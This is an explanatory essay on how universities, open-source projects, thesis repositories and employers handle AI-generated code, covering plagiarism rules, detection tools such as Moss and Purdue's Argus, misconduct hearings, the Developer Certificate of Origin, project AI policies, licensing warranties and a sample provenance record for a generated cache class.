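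A lecturer might ask why the cache's `get` method removes an item and immediately puts it back. A student who understands the code would answer that this moves the item to the end of the queue, so the cache discards it last. The lecturer could then ask her to change the method so that looking up an item no longer counts as using it. A student who had only memorised a description of the code would find this harder.

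Asking students to explain their code tests whether they understand it better than whether they wrote it. A student can learn to defend every line of a generated class, or forget why she wrote something herself six weeks ago. In a case summarised in the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), an English or Welsh university gave a student zero after a viva, an oral examination, in which they had shown little understanding of their coursework. The student said the viva had taken place so long after submission that it affected their recall. The OIA upheld the complaint, finding that the university had relied too heavily on the viva and had not given the student a fair chance to respond, according to Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool*. A lecturer who wants to use an explanation as evidence should therefore ask for it within days of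 submission.

### Licences hardly appear in the rules

None of the 27 Canadian institutions in Ho and colleagues' study addressed the licensing or provenance of generated code in student work, although 23 mentioned copyright or intellectual property somewhere in their AI guidance. Twelve mentioned code, usually as one item in a list of things AI can produce. None named a coding assistant such as GitHub Copilot.

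Ho and colleagues collected up to four documents per institution on 1 October 2026 and left out department and course pages, where rules about code are most likely to appear. An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, classified the documents. When it classified a sample again, 88.4% of the labels matched those from its first pass, which shows consistency but not accuracy. The researchers reviewed the source documents, but no person classified them independently.

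Students can't rely on course pages for guidance on the licence of generated code. The policies from Acadia, Swarthmore, BYU, Georgia Tech, Pomona and Kansas State have no rule about it. Georgia Tech's ban on copying from GitHub or Stack Overflow would avoid many licence problems, but it is meant to make students do their own work. Bologna lists "Risk of copyright infringement" among the points to watch when generating code, but its practical advice on copyright is about having permission to upload protected documents to the tool.

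An introductory programming course in electrical engineering at the University of Manchester does discuss licences in *Student use of Artificial Intelligence and Internet resources*, which warns students that other people's functions can end up "leaking into your code" and that the programmer is responsible. It tells them to make sure the training code meets any licence requirements, though it says this is "quite hard to do". Students using a commercial model can't do this, because they can't inspect the training data. They would do better to check the output for matches with existing code.

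Ho and colleagues propose a rule that any course could adopt, which makes students responsible for the security of the generated code they hand in and for any licence conflicts it causes. The rule is a useful warning, but it does not tell students how to meet that responsibility. A course that adopts it would also need to teach them how to search for matching code and keep the copyright and licence notices.

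### Is it plagiarism if no author is wronged?

Acadia defines plagiarism as passing off "the ideas or words of another" as one's own. A student could object that a model is not "another" in this sense because it has no career or reputation that depends on credit. If the 60 lines match nobody's program, no programmer has lost anything, so it is hard to say whom she has plagiarised.

A student who submits unedited AI-written code as her own has arguably deceived her lecturer, even if the model isn't a victim. Similarly, a student who submits a ghostwritten essay as her own is cheating, even though the ghostwriter consented and was paid. Purdue University's *Responding to Academic Dishonesty* quotes a 1972 rule that lists ghostwritten papers and plagiarism as separate examples of dishonesty. The University of Toronto has a catch-all offence that covers "misrepresentation not otherwise described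 in the Code" for academic advantage, and has used it in a case about a term test. A university with such a rule doesn't have to decide whether a model can be a victim.

A student who owns AI-written code can still deceive by handing it in as her own work. The *AI Guidelines for students* from Linnaeus University in Sweden tell students that they own the rights to text they have generated but cannot present it in full as self-produced. The ownership claim is doubtful for a text with no human author, but the rule about presentation is right, because a person can own an essay that she did not write.

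The deception argument does not apply to a student whose file begins with the full citation above, because she has misled nobody. Calling the pasted code plagiarism, as Acadia would, uses the word too broadly. Charging her with breaking the course's rules would be more accurate. Ohio State University's *Academic Misconduct Annual Report 2024 2025* lists this as a separate charge, which generally accompanies more specific ones.

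The argument that copying prevents learning also applies to disclosed code, because instructors set exercises such as writing a cache to teach students, not to obtain the code. The Manchester course compares copying to running a marathon by getting on a bike halfway. BYU says its course emphasises debugging, comprehension and thinking about whole systems, and that pasting code bypasses all three.

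This argument is weaker when a student has already written several caches and would learn little from another. Lecturers also normally respond to a lack of learning with a low mark, not a misconduct charge. The lecturer can reply that a grade should measure what each student can do, which requires everyone to work under the same conditions. That is a good reason to ban generated code in advance or give no credit for it, but deception is a stronger reason to punish a student who hid it.

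Handing in AI-written code can also wrong another programmer. If the model memorised the submitted class from somebody's library, the programmer who wrote it loses credit, although the student doesn't know it. Her ignorance affects how much she is to blame, but she can't argue that the code has no human author.

### What students do, and what they think is wrong

*LLM Use, Cheating, and Academic Integrity in Software Engineering Education* (de Souza Santos, Destefanis and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 116 undergraduates from several countries described using language models in ways they thought broke the rules. Most were recruited through Prolific, an online platform for survey participants. Eighty-two students (71%) had used them this way in programming assignments or labs, 34 (29%) in quizzes and 17 (15%) in major exams.

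These figures do not show how common cheating is. The researchers recruited students who had already used models in coursework, first asked them for an example of breaking the rules, and relied on their self-reports. The category of programming assignments also includes debugging and code that students edited, so the share who pasted in a complete answer unchanged is unknown.

The survey is more informative about why students did it. Ninety (78%) blamed a heavy workload or overlapping deadlines. One had a Python assignment due in four hours. Thirty-nine (34%) mentioned unclear or missing rules, and the same number believed nobody would detect it. Only 27 said their courses had explained the expectations clearly and explicitly. Clearer rules would probably help some of these students, but not those who knew the rules and ran out of time.

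Afterwards, 42 students felt indifferent and 24 felt guilty. Even so, 99 of the 116 expected to lose skills by relying on models this way, so most agreed with their lecturers about the harm.

*Did Alice Do Wrong?* (Harrington, Zlotnikova and colleagues, 2025) examines how students judge other people's behaviour. In autumn 2024, the researchers gave eight short stories about a programming student called Alice to 262 students at the University of Toronto Scarborough and 48 at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea. In one story, she reads generated code, closes the window and writes her own. In another, she pastes a corrected function into her assignment. The students rated on a five-point scale whether Alice had acted unethically and whether she had broken their university's rules.

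The Canadian students were stricter than the Korean students, although both universities left the decision to instructors and the surveyed courses had the same policy. The Canadian students' average ratings were 2.6 for unethical behaviour and 2.81 for rule-breaking, compared with 1.78 and 1.80 in Korea. In both groups, the amount of generated code in the final submission affected the ratings far more than Alice's understanding of it or the stage at which she used the tool.

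Harrington and colleagues attribute the gap between the countries to cultural attitudes to authority and individual achievement. One university in each country is weak evidence for that, especially as the Canadian students were taking introductory programming and most of the Korean students were in later years of data science courses. The researchers found no significant effect of year of study, but they warn that students in different countries may use rating scales differently.

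The finding about the amount of code also has a weakness. The researchers classed the amount as "high" in one story where Alice copies only five lines into her own function, and in another where she finds solutions online and uses AI only to learn which one works. None of the stories has her submit a complete AI-generated assignment unedited. The ratings suggest that students would judge this harshly, but the researchers did not ask them about it.

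### Why similarity checkers miss generated code

Programming lecturers have long relied on software that compares students' submissions with each other. *On Plagiarism and Software Plagiarism* (2026) identifies Moss as the most widely used. In a class of 200, the software compares 19,900 pairs of submissions and flags the few that share suspicious amounts of code. This works when one student copies from another, but code from an AI model may not match any other submission.

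*Fooling MOSS Detection with Pretrained Language Models* (Biderman and Raff, 2022) describes a test done before ChatGPT existed, in which GPT-J, an early open model, was used to solve introductory programming assignments. The solutions varied in structure, and Moss did not flag them. *The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming* (2025) describes a real case in which neither Moss nor the checker in the course's Kattis platform flagged a student's code, because nobody else's code resembled it. The student could not explain the code adequately and eventually admitted using ChatGPT "to debug".

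*Is ChatGPT 3 safe for students?* (2024) reported a different result. A plagiarism tool flagged 38% of ChatGPT's answers to simple programming tasks, and a Google search found matches for 96%. The results probably differ because these searches compared the answers with the web, which is full of solutions to simple exercises, rather than with other students' submissions. The model is long out of date, but the paper's warning that students who all use one tool may receive similar code still applies, particularly when they paste in the same assignment text.

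Matching submissions are harder to interpret when students use the same AI model, because it can give them similar code. Pomona's honesty policy treats identical or nearly identical submissions as "conclusive evidence of plagiarism". Suppose two students who have never met ask the same tool for a cache and receive almost the same class. In a Tier 0 course, both have broken the rules, but neither copied from the other, so a panel that tries to identify which student shared her work will accuse someone falsely. In a Tier 2 course where both disclosed the tool, they have done nothing wrong. Two honest students can also write nearly identical insertion sorts on their own. *On Plagiarism and Software Plagiarism* quotes better advice, that after a person has examined the code, "the argument for plagiarism should stand on its own", whether Moss or a human first noticed the match.

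Other software tries to recognise AI output directly, but many universities distrust it. Of the 14 Canadian research universities in Ho and colleagues' study, seven discourage or do not support AI detectors, and in 2025 Waterloo switched off the one in Turnitin, a widely used plagiarism checker. Chopra (2026) reports in *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* that universities in the United States are also turning away from detectors.

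### How Purdue's Argus works

Instructors at Purdue University in Indiana built a system that also looks at how a program was written. In their second-level C programming course, students work on a university server that saves a copy of their code every time they compile and test it. The system, described in *Argus* (Racovan, May and colleagues, 2026), uses this history to give each student a score.

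The score adds up several kinds of clue. Some are C features that the course has not taught, or habits that don't fit its style rules. Staff chose these partly by giving old assignments to current models and studying the answers. A clue counts for less if it appears in much of the class's work, since the assignment may be the cause. Argus also flags when a student finishes an assignment unusually fast, and when at least 30 new lines appear at a rate of 15 or more a minute. Pasting in a C version of the 60-line cache class all at once would trigger this last check.

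Racovan and colleagues ran Argus on 42,695 submissions from 3,893 student enrolments over six spring semesters of the course. They compared the scores with results in supervised exams, where students wrote code without help.

| Spring semester | Average score | Correlation with exam results |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.1 | 0.16 |
| 2022 | 0.5 | Near zero |
| 2023 | 2.0 | Near zero |
| 2024 | 1.8 | −0.24 |
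| 2025 | 4.2 | −0.45 |
| 2026 | 11.9 | −0.54 |

In spring 2026, three members of staff independently reviewed the 300 students with the highest scores, plus anyone in the top 150 for a single assignment. They then met to agree on each case, giving students the benefit of the doubt. They flagged 267 of the 584 students who had completed the first midterm exam (45.7%). The flagged students averaged 61.9% across the three exams, compared with 73.5% for the others. Moss, run alongside, found only two or three suspicious pairs per assignment.

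### How accurate is it?

Racovan and colleagues give no accuracy or false-positive rate for spring 2026, and they could not have calculated one without knowing which students had used a model. They report that four of the 150 highest-scoring cases lacked enough evidence to pursue, but this 2.7% is not an error rate. The reviewers saw the scores and the clues that Argus had highlighted, so their agreement with it is not an independent test, and the paper does not compare their decisions with confessions or hearing results.

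The low averages in 2020 and 2022 are better evidence, because hardly any students could have used a capable model then. If Argus often gave high scores to ordinary student code, those averages should have been higher. But an average can hide a few students with high scores, and the paper does not report how many students from those years would have reached the reviewers. Students who write their own code may also write it differently now, for example if they learn C from chatbot explanations.

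The exam results suggest that many students relied on models and learned less, but they are weak evidence about any individual. With a correlation of −0.54, the scores account for about 29% of the variation in exam results, and plenty of students do badly in exams for other reasons. Weaker students may also be more likely to use a model in the first place.

Even a small error rate matters in a class this size. If 320 of the 584 students wrote all their own code, and the whole process, including the human review, wrongly flagged 2% of them, six or seven of the 267 students would be innocent. Racovan and colleagues describe Argus as a way to decide which cases to examine and never treat a high score as evidence of misconduct. The median review took about a minute and a half per student, which is enough to decide who needs a closer look but not to find someone guilty.

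### What the evidence can establish in a hearing

A panel has to decide what the student did and whether her course prohibited it. The saved history can show that 60 lines appeared within a minute, but not where they came from. She could have written them in another editor and pasted them in, as Racovan and colleagues acknowledge, or copied them from a classmate. In a course with BYU's rules, she might also have accepted a series of permitted autocomplete suggestions, which can easily add 15 lines a minute.

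Comments that mention a model by name are much stronger evidence. Argus searches for these, which students leave behind when they copy too much of an answer. Saved versions can also show a student removing suspicious features shortly before the deadline. Code far beyond the course points to AI use unless the student can explain where she learned it. A chat log that contains the submitted code would normally settle the matter. Ordinary code is very hard to judge, and if its history shows nothing suspicious, there may be no case. An instructor at the University of Chicago told the Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, that she had "more suspicions than we have concrete evidence".

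The working history can also help the student. If she wrote the class in another editor, its saved versions would show the code growing line by line. Unusual timing can have other innocent causes. The Indiana Lawyer's *Case spotlights challenges in detecting AI in student work* is about a law student with a disability whom Purdue's online university dismissed after three misconduct findings. She says she dictates her assignments, with the university's approval, which makes her text appear faster than if she typed it.

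How much evidence a panel needs depends on the country and the institution. Many English universities decide on the balance of probabilities, which means they accept the explanation most likely to be true. NIoT's *Academic Misconduct Policy and Procedure* sets the same standard for a teacher-training provider. The Dutch Council of State, the country's highest court for such disputes, set a higher standard in three rulings in the summer of 2026. It held that a university must establish AI fraud "beyond reasonable doubt", as Erasmus Magazine's *AI in thesis is not always fraud, rules highest education court* reports.

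These two cases were about text, but their reasoning also applies to code. A student in Groningen had false references in his bibliography. He said ChatGPT had introduced them while reorganising it, and he produced an earlier version without the errors. According to Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* (2026), the university thought three references in his main text were also invented, but the judge searched for the sources and found all three. The court cleared him of fraud. A student in Maastricht also said her errors were honest mistakes, and submitted her old notes as evidence. The judge could not find the errors in the notes, and the student lost, even though there was no conclusive proof against her.

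If a student says she wrote the code in another editor, the panel should ask for that editor's files and compare them with the submission before deciding. It should also give her the evidence, including the particular lines and times, and not just a score she cannot rebut.

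## What changes when the code leaves the course

Over the next two years, the student offers her 60-line cache class to an open-source project, builds it into a company-sponsored final-year project, includes it in the thesis she deposits with her university, and takes it to a start-up that hires her. Her lecturer mainly wanted to know how she had produced the code, but the new recipients ask her to sign statements about who created it, who owns it and whether she may pass it on. Most of these forms are designed for code written by a person.

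### The Developer Certificate of Origin, clause by clause

Many open-source projects accept a change only if its commit message includes a line beginning `Signed-off-by:`, followed by the contributor's name and email address. By adding this line, the contributor certifies the Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin* (DCO). Linux developers introduced the DCO in 2004, a year after the company SCO sued IBM over code in Linux. A contributor certifies clause (a), (b) or (c), as well as clause (d).

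Clause (a) of the Developer Certificate of Origin covers a contribution "created in whole or in part by me" that the contributor has the right to submit under the file's licence. A student who submits only the pasted AI-written file would find it hard to claim that she created any part of it. The claim is easier to make if she rewrote some of the methods or wrote the larger feature around the generated class. She also needs the right to submit the code, which is a problem only if the lines belong to somebody else.

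Under clause (b), the contributor states that her work is based on earlier work that, "to the best of my knowledge", has a suitable open-source licence. This suits a programmer who adapts a library she has found, but the student knows of no earlier work, so she has no licence to check and no basis for the statement. If she searches and finds an MIT-licensed original, clause (b) fits well, and she can submit the code with the original's notice.

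Clause (c) applies when the contributor received the code from "some other person" who has already certified it, and she has not modified it. Unedited AI output meets only the last condition, because a model is not a person and cannot certify anything. OpenAI and Anthropic don't certify the code either, since their terms supply output on personal plans "as is".

Under clause (d), the student accepts that her contribution and sign-off are public and that the project keeps a record of them indefinitely. This is easy to accept for generated code, but if a programmer recognises the class in 2035, the student's name and email address will be next to it.

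### How sure must a contributor be?

The project behind QEMU, a program that lets one kind of computer run software made for another, used to ban AI-generated code because of the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). Its *Code provenance* policy required contributors to fully understand the copyright and licence status of what they submitted. The project called the status of AI output "ill-defined" and considered it unclear how anyone could comply with clauses (b) or (c) of the DCO.

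Red Hat thinks this reading is too strict. Contributors have always signed off on routine code that copyright doesn't protect, so the DCO can't require every line to be creative expression. In its view, contributors take responsibility by stating that they believe they have the right to submit the code, and maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, can expect them to have done some checking. Red Hat acknowledges that it has a commercial interest in AI.

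Red Hat is right that the clauses don't mention creativity. But even on its reading, a student who pastes in the class and signs without checking anything has a problem. Red Hat advises developers to turn on any feature that flags matches with open-source code and to review generated code as carefully as any other contribution.

In May 2026, Bonzini (2026), in *[PATCH v2] docs/devel*, proposed relaxing QEMU's ban. He agreed that the DCO concerns the legal right to contribute, and he noted that projects accepting AI-assisted code had not had serious legal trouble. But he did not think attentiveness and oversight were a practical defence against copied code. He wanted to allow AI only for contributions QEMU could easily remove later: tests, documentation, mechanical changes, and bug fixes of up to 20 lines. Anything else, such as a new 60-line cache class, would need a maintainer's agreement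 beforehand.

Another QEMU developer, Peter Maydell, objected to that exception. He argued that one maintainer should not be able to waive the limit if it exists so that the project can remove tainted code. Michael Tsirkin replied that a maintainer might judge some code to be so specific to QEMU that accidental copying was almost impossible. A textbook cache would fail Tsirkin's test because thousands of similar ones exist.

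QEMU changed its rules in December 2026, according to OpenNET's *Проект QEMU разрешил ограниченный приём изменений, созданных при помощи AI* (2026). Contributors may now submit some AI-generated code if they label it with an `AI-used-for:` line and take responsibility for it. The developers have not yet agreed on large changes. Contributors must also write their own messages to maintainers, though they may use AI to correct the grammar.

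### Projects that refuse generated code

In April 2024 the council of Gentoo, a Linux distribution, banned contributions made with AI language tools, citing copyright, quality and ethics. A month later the NetBSD operating system project adopted a rule that AI-generated code is presumed to be "tainted". Its developers may not add such code without written approval from the project's core team.

On 11 November 2026, Open Source Says No, a website that tracks open-source projects' AI policies, listed 22 projects with bans. The bans vary in scope. The Servo browser engine refuses any content from language models. The maintainers of stb, a collection of small C libraries, also refuse code that an AI tool has only reviewed, so a student who wrote every line by hand and then asked ChatGPT to look for bugs could not submit that code. Meilisearch, which makes a search engine, bans AI-generated material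 in contributions from outsiders.

Projects' rules on AI-generated code change quickly. Linuxiac's *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy* (2026) reports that Libreboot, a project for free start-up firmware, replaced its total ban in November with a policy of reducing generated code and allowing exceptions where necessary. In autumn 2026, nyalldawson's *Add QEP428* proposed tightening the policy of QGIS, a mapping program, to a strict "NOT ALLOWED". A student should read a project's current rules on the day she submits.

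Projects can't reliably enforce a ban on AI-written code. The FSFE considers it nearly impossible to tell whether a person or a model wrote a given line, so maintainers depend on contributors' honesty. If the student sends the cache class to Servo without comment, she implies that no model wrote it.

Projects may restrict AI-generated code for reasons besides copyright, which a clean licence check would not resolve. The Godot Foundation's *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (2026) explains that Godot, a game engine, has too few qualified reviewers. Generated contributions take less effort to make but as much work to review. Reviewers also find such contributions demoralising, because they volunteer partly to teach newcomers who might become maintainers, and their feedback may reach only a model.

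### Projects that accept it

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, accepts AI-generated code. Its *AI Coding Assistants* page forbids AI agents from adding a sign-off, because "Only humans can legally certify" the Developer Certificate of Origin. The person who submits the code must review all of it, check the licences and take full responsibility. The code must also be compatible with version 2 of the GNU General Public License, which rules out code available only under version 3.

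For part of 2026, the kernel also required contributors to disclose AI use in an `Assisted-by:` line. The line had to identify the model until July, when Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, objected that this gave "free advertising to proprietary software companies" and gave reviewers little information. Under the next version of the Linux kernel page, contributors only had to write `Assisted-by: LLM`. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reports that the developers dropped the label in October. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) adds that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called a ban on AI "utterly stupid".

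The Software Freedom Conservancy had recommended much fuller disclosure in June. According to the FSFE, the Conservancy wants contributors to record the AI system they used, its version and how it helped, in a machine-readable form in the commit history. The kernel's approach is simpler and still leaves one person responsible for each change. But if a court later ruled that generated code has no copyright, or someone found that a particular model had copied a library, kernel developers would struggle to identify which files to check. The Conservancy's approach would make that search possible, at least for code from contributors who had followed it.

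The OpenInfra Foundation, which hosts cloud software projects, generally permits AI-assisted contributions if contributors and reviewers follow its checklists. Its projects use Apache 2.0 or other approved open-source licences, and anything a contributor includes must be compatible with the project's licence. Code from a GPL library would therefore be a problem in an Apache-licensed OpenInfra project, even though the Linux kernel might accept the same code under GPLv2.

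Google Summer of Code pays newcomers to work on open-source software with a mentor. Google requires participants to release their code under an open-source licence, and they must pass their mentors' evaluations to be paid. Each participant contributes to a host project with its own rules, and past hosts include Gentoo, NetBSD and QEMU. If the student used the cache class in a Gentoo project, she would break Gentoo's ban on AI-written code, even though she could legally release the code under an open-source licence. She should ask her mentor before she writes her proposal, since a plan that relies on a coding agent may be acceptable to only some hosts.

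### Whose name belongs on the file

When the student first published her project, she put her own name in the MIT notice. Red Hat sees no need to change existing notices when a contributor adds some generated code to a file, because licences cover only the parts that copyright protects. It says a copyright and licence notice may be inappropriate in a file written entirely by a model until people have added enough for copyright to protect. On that advice, `cache.py` should have no notice of its own, while the rest of her project keeps its MIT licence.

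Red Hat also suggests that the owner of an entirely generated repository could add a very permissive text such as the Unlicense, because open-source users expect a licence file, even though that text assumes a copyright exists. If people later make substantial contributions, the maintainers can choose another licence, because there are no earlier human contributors to ask for permission.

Under the heading "Copyfraud", a word that usually means claiming copyright in something nobody owns, the FSFE warns that developers may feel pressure to hide their use of AI because this simplifies licensing and copyright notices. It adds that hiding it can cause serious legal problems later. The student's original notice was an honest mistake, but leaving it unchanged after learning this would be harder to defend.

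The FSFE also advises developers who want to license a program as free software to design its structure themselves, not have a model produce all of it, and keep a record of what they wrote, selected, arranged and changed. Red Hat asks less of contributors. It wants them to mark substantial AI use with a comment or a line in the commit message, but sees no need to disclose that a tool completed a variable name.

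### Depositing the thesis

Universities usually publish theses in an online repository, and many run it on the open-source program DSpace. DSpace comes with a sample deposit licence, which each university can adapt, in which the author grants the university a non-exclusive licence to reproduce and distribute the work. She also states that it is her original work, that she has the right to grant the licence and that, to the best of her knowledge, it infringes nobody's copyright. If the work contains material whose copyright she doesn't hold, she must have the copyright owner's unrestricted permission and identify the material clearly.

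"Original" could have its copyright meaning or its academic meaning here. The student's thesis as a whole easily meets the copyright standard because she wrote the text. If she prints the cache class in an appendix, she can also defend the claim that the thesis is academically original, provided she credits the model and her department allowed that use. Without the credit, a reader would assume she wrote the code.

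The clause about other people's material is hard to apply to generated code. She doesn't hold the copyright in the 60 lines, but if nobody does, she has no owner to ask for permission. The sensible reading is that she needs none. If 50 of the lines turn out to come from a GPL library, she has permission only on the GPL's conditions, so it is not "unrestricted". She could take the code out of the thesis and link to a separate repository with the right licence, or ask the library's owner for wider permission.

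ProQuest, which distributes many American dissertations, has used a stricter agreement. Authors warrant that they hold the copyright in the work and have the necessary rights to any third-party material in it, and they promise to indemnify ProQuest against claims. The student can say she holds the copyright in the thesis, much as Kashtanova did for her comic book, without owning every line in the appendix. But if the appendix infringed, she could owe ProQuest its costs under that promise, even if she had never heard of the library.

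German theses usually include a signed declaration that the author worked independently and named all aids used. Some universities require it as an affirmation in lieu of an oath, and knowingly making a false one can be a crime. Leaving an AI model out of such an affirmation is much more serious than omitting a comment that credits it in weekly homework.

### Sponsors, universities and a missing copyright

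Students normally own the copyright in their coursework because they are not the university's employees. University policies make exceptions, most often for paid research, projects with outside funding, and work that relies heavily on university resources. Some universities go further, such as Oxford, which under its Statute XVI claims certain kinds of work that students create in the course of their studies, including works generated by hardware or software that the university owns or operates. The clause is much older than chatbots, but it might cover code from a model running on Oxford's own computers. It probably doesn't cover code from a personal ChatGPT account.

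A company that sponsors a capstone, a large project at the end of a degree, often wants to own the result. Students may have to sign an agreement before they join. It typically requires them to keep the company's information secret and assign their rights in the project, and it may let them show the work in a portfolio. When the rights transfer depends on the wording. A student who signs "I hereby assign" transfers them at once, or as soon as they come into existence, while one who signs "I agree to assign" promises to sign a transfer later.

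Neither wording can transfer a copyright that doesn't exist. The company gets the copyright in the code the student wrote by hand, but it probably gets only the file for the cache class, not a copyright in it. If she also warranted that she was the sole author of everything, she has broken that promise, although the company would have trouble showing much loss over 60 lines that a programmer can replace in an afternoon.

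In other countries, a student may have rights she can assign, such as a section 9(3) copyright in Britain. According to the FSFE, Ukraine instead has a special right that covers computer-generated output and can belong to the program's lawful user. A Ukrainian sponsor could ask her to assign that right. Ukrainian courts haven't yet worked out the details, and most EU countries have no such right.

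A sponsor can also protect unowned code by contract and secrecy. A student who promised to keep the project confidential must do so whether or not copyright protects the code, but her promise doesn't bind a stranger who finds the code on her public GitHub page. Trade secret law requires the company to take reasonable steps to keep the information secret. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) warns that employees who put source code or internal designs into outside AI tools without controls can weaken a trade secret claim. The student could cause the same problem by pasting the sponsor's code into her personal chatbot account, and the sponsor may care more about that than about who owns the chatbot's output.

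### What the start-up's investors want to know

The start-up that hires the student will normally own the copyright in code she writes for her job. The cache class is older than the job, so her contract may ask her to list it as earlier work or not to bring in outside code without approval. Her employer then has to make its own promises when it raises money, sells software to a large customer or looks for a buyer. A contract might contain this warranty (the wording is invented):

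```text
The Company owns all rights in the Software. The Software does
not infringe the rights of any third party.
```

A warranty is a promise that a statement is true. If the statement is false, the other side can claim compensation for its loss, usually even if the company made an honest mistake. The first sentence is probably untrue for `cache.py` in the United States, because the company can't own rights that nobody has. The second is true unless the model copied protected code instead of writing the class from general patterns.

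A careful lawyer would change the first sentence to say that the company "owns or has the right to use" the software, which is true even of code that nobody owns. The company could also list generated files as exceptions in a schedule to the contract, and limit the second sentence to infringement it knows about. An investor might accept these changes if a model had written only a cache, but if it had written the algorithm the whole business depends on, the investor would want to know why a competitor couldn't copy it, and might pay less.

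A buyer often commissions a code audit before signing. Suppose the auditor runs a scanner that compares fingerprints of the start-up's code with a large collection of open-source software, and it finds that 50 lines of `cache.py` match a GPL library. A person then compares the files, checks which came first and asks how the start-up distributes its product. If the start-up ships the matching class inside a closed program, it will probably have to replace that class before the sale. This would be easy because Python's standard library includes a cache of this kind. Replacing a copied component that is used throughout the product could delay or end the deal.

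A scanner checks for copying and can't show who wrote the code, so it can test the second sentence of the warranty but hardly the first. To check the first, an auditor needs records. Taylor Wessing advises companies to note where they used AI alongside their software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product. It also recommends treating every non-trivial generated snippet as third-party code that needs a review, a scan and an attribution check. Developers shouldn't rely on a model's output that labels its code as MIT-licensed, because the model may have no source for that label.

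The audit also covers libraries that the company only downloads. Taylor Wessing gives the example of chardet, where a project that updated automatically would have received the MIT-licensed rewrite without anyone deciding whether to accept the relicensing. An auditor could therefore ask the student about chardet even if she had written all her own code by hand.

### A provenance record for `cache.py`

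The student can answer most of these questions from a short record, if she makes it when she pastes in the code. In two years she is unlikely to remember the prompt, and the chat may be gone. Her record could look like this:

```text
File:        cache.py, 60 lines
Tool:        ChatGPT, GPT-5.2, personal account
Date:        14 January 2026
Prompt:      "Write a Python cache class that drops the least
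             recently used result when it is full."
             No other files or text provided.
Changes:     Renamed "items" to "results". Nothing else.
Match check: Searched GitHub and the web for two comments and
             one error message on 14 January. No match found.
Licence:     No known source. I claim no copyright in this file.
             If I have any rights, I license them under MIT.
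```

Each entry helps her with different declarations:

| Entry | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Tool | An AI label in a commit message, the list of aids in a thesis, and an employer's list of generated files |
| Date | A claim that the file is older than a job or sponsored project, and a comparison with any matching file found later |
| Prompt | A statement about who made the creative choices, and a promise that no confidential material went into the chat |
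| Changes | "Created in whole or in part by me" in the DCO, and any claim to own or assign copyright |
| Match check | "To the best of my knowledge" in the DCO or a deposit form, and a warranty that the code does not infringe |
| Licence | The right to submit the file to a project or license it to a repository |

Her record doesn't support every declaration. The "Changes" entry shows that she altered one name, so she would be unwise to sign clause (a) for this file alone or to tell a sponsor that she is its author. The match check covers three phrases, which is weak support for a warranty that isn't limited to what she knows. If a later scan finds the code in a library, she should add the result and the library's licence to the record, and tell everyone who relied on the earlier version.
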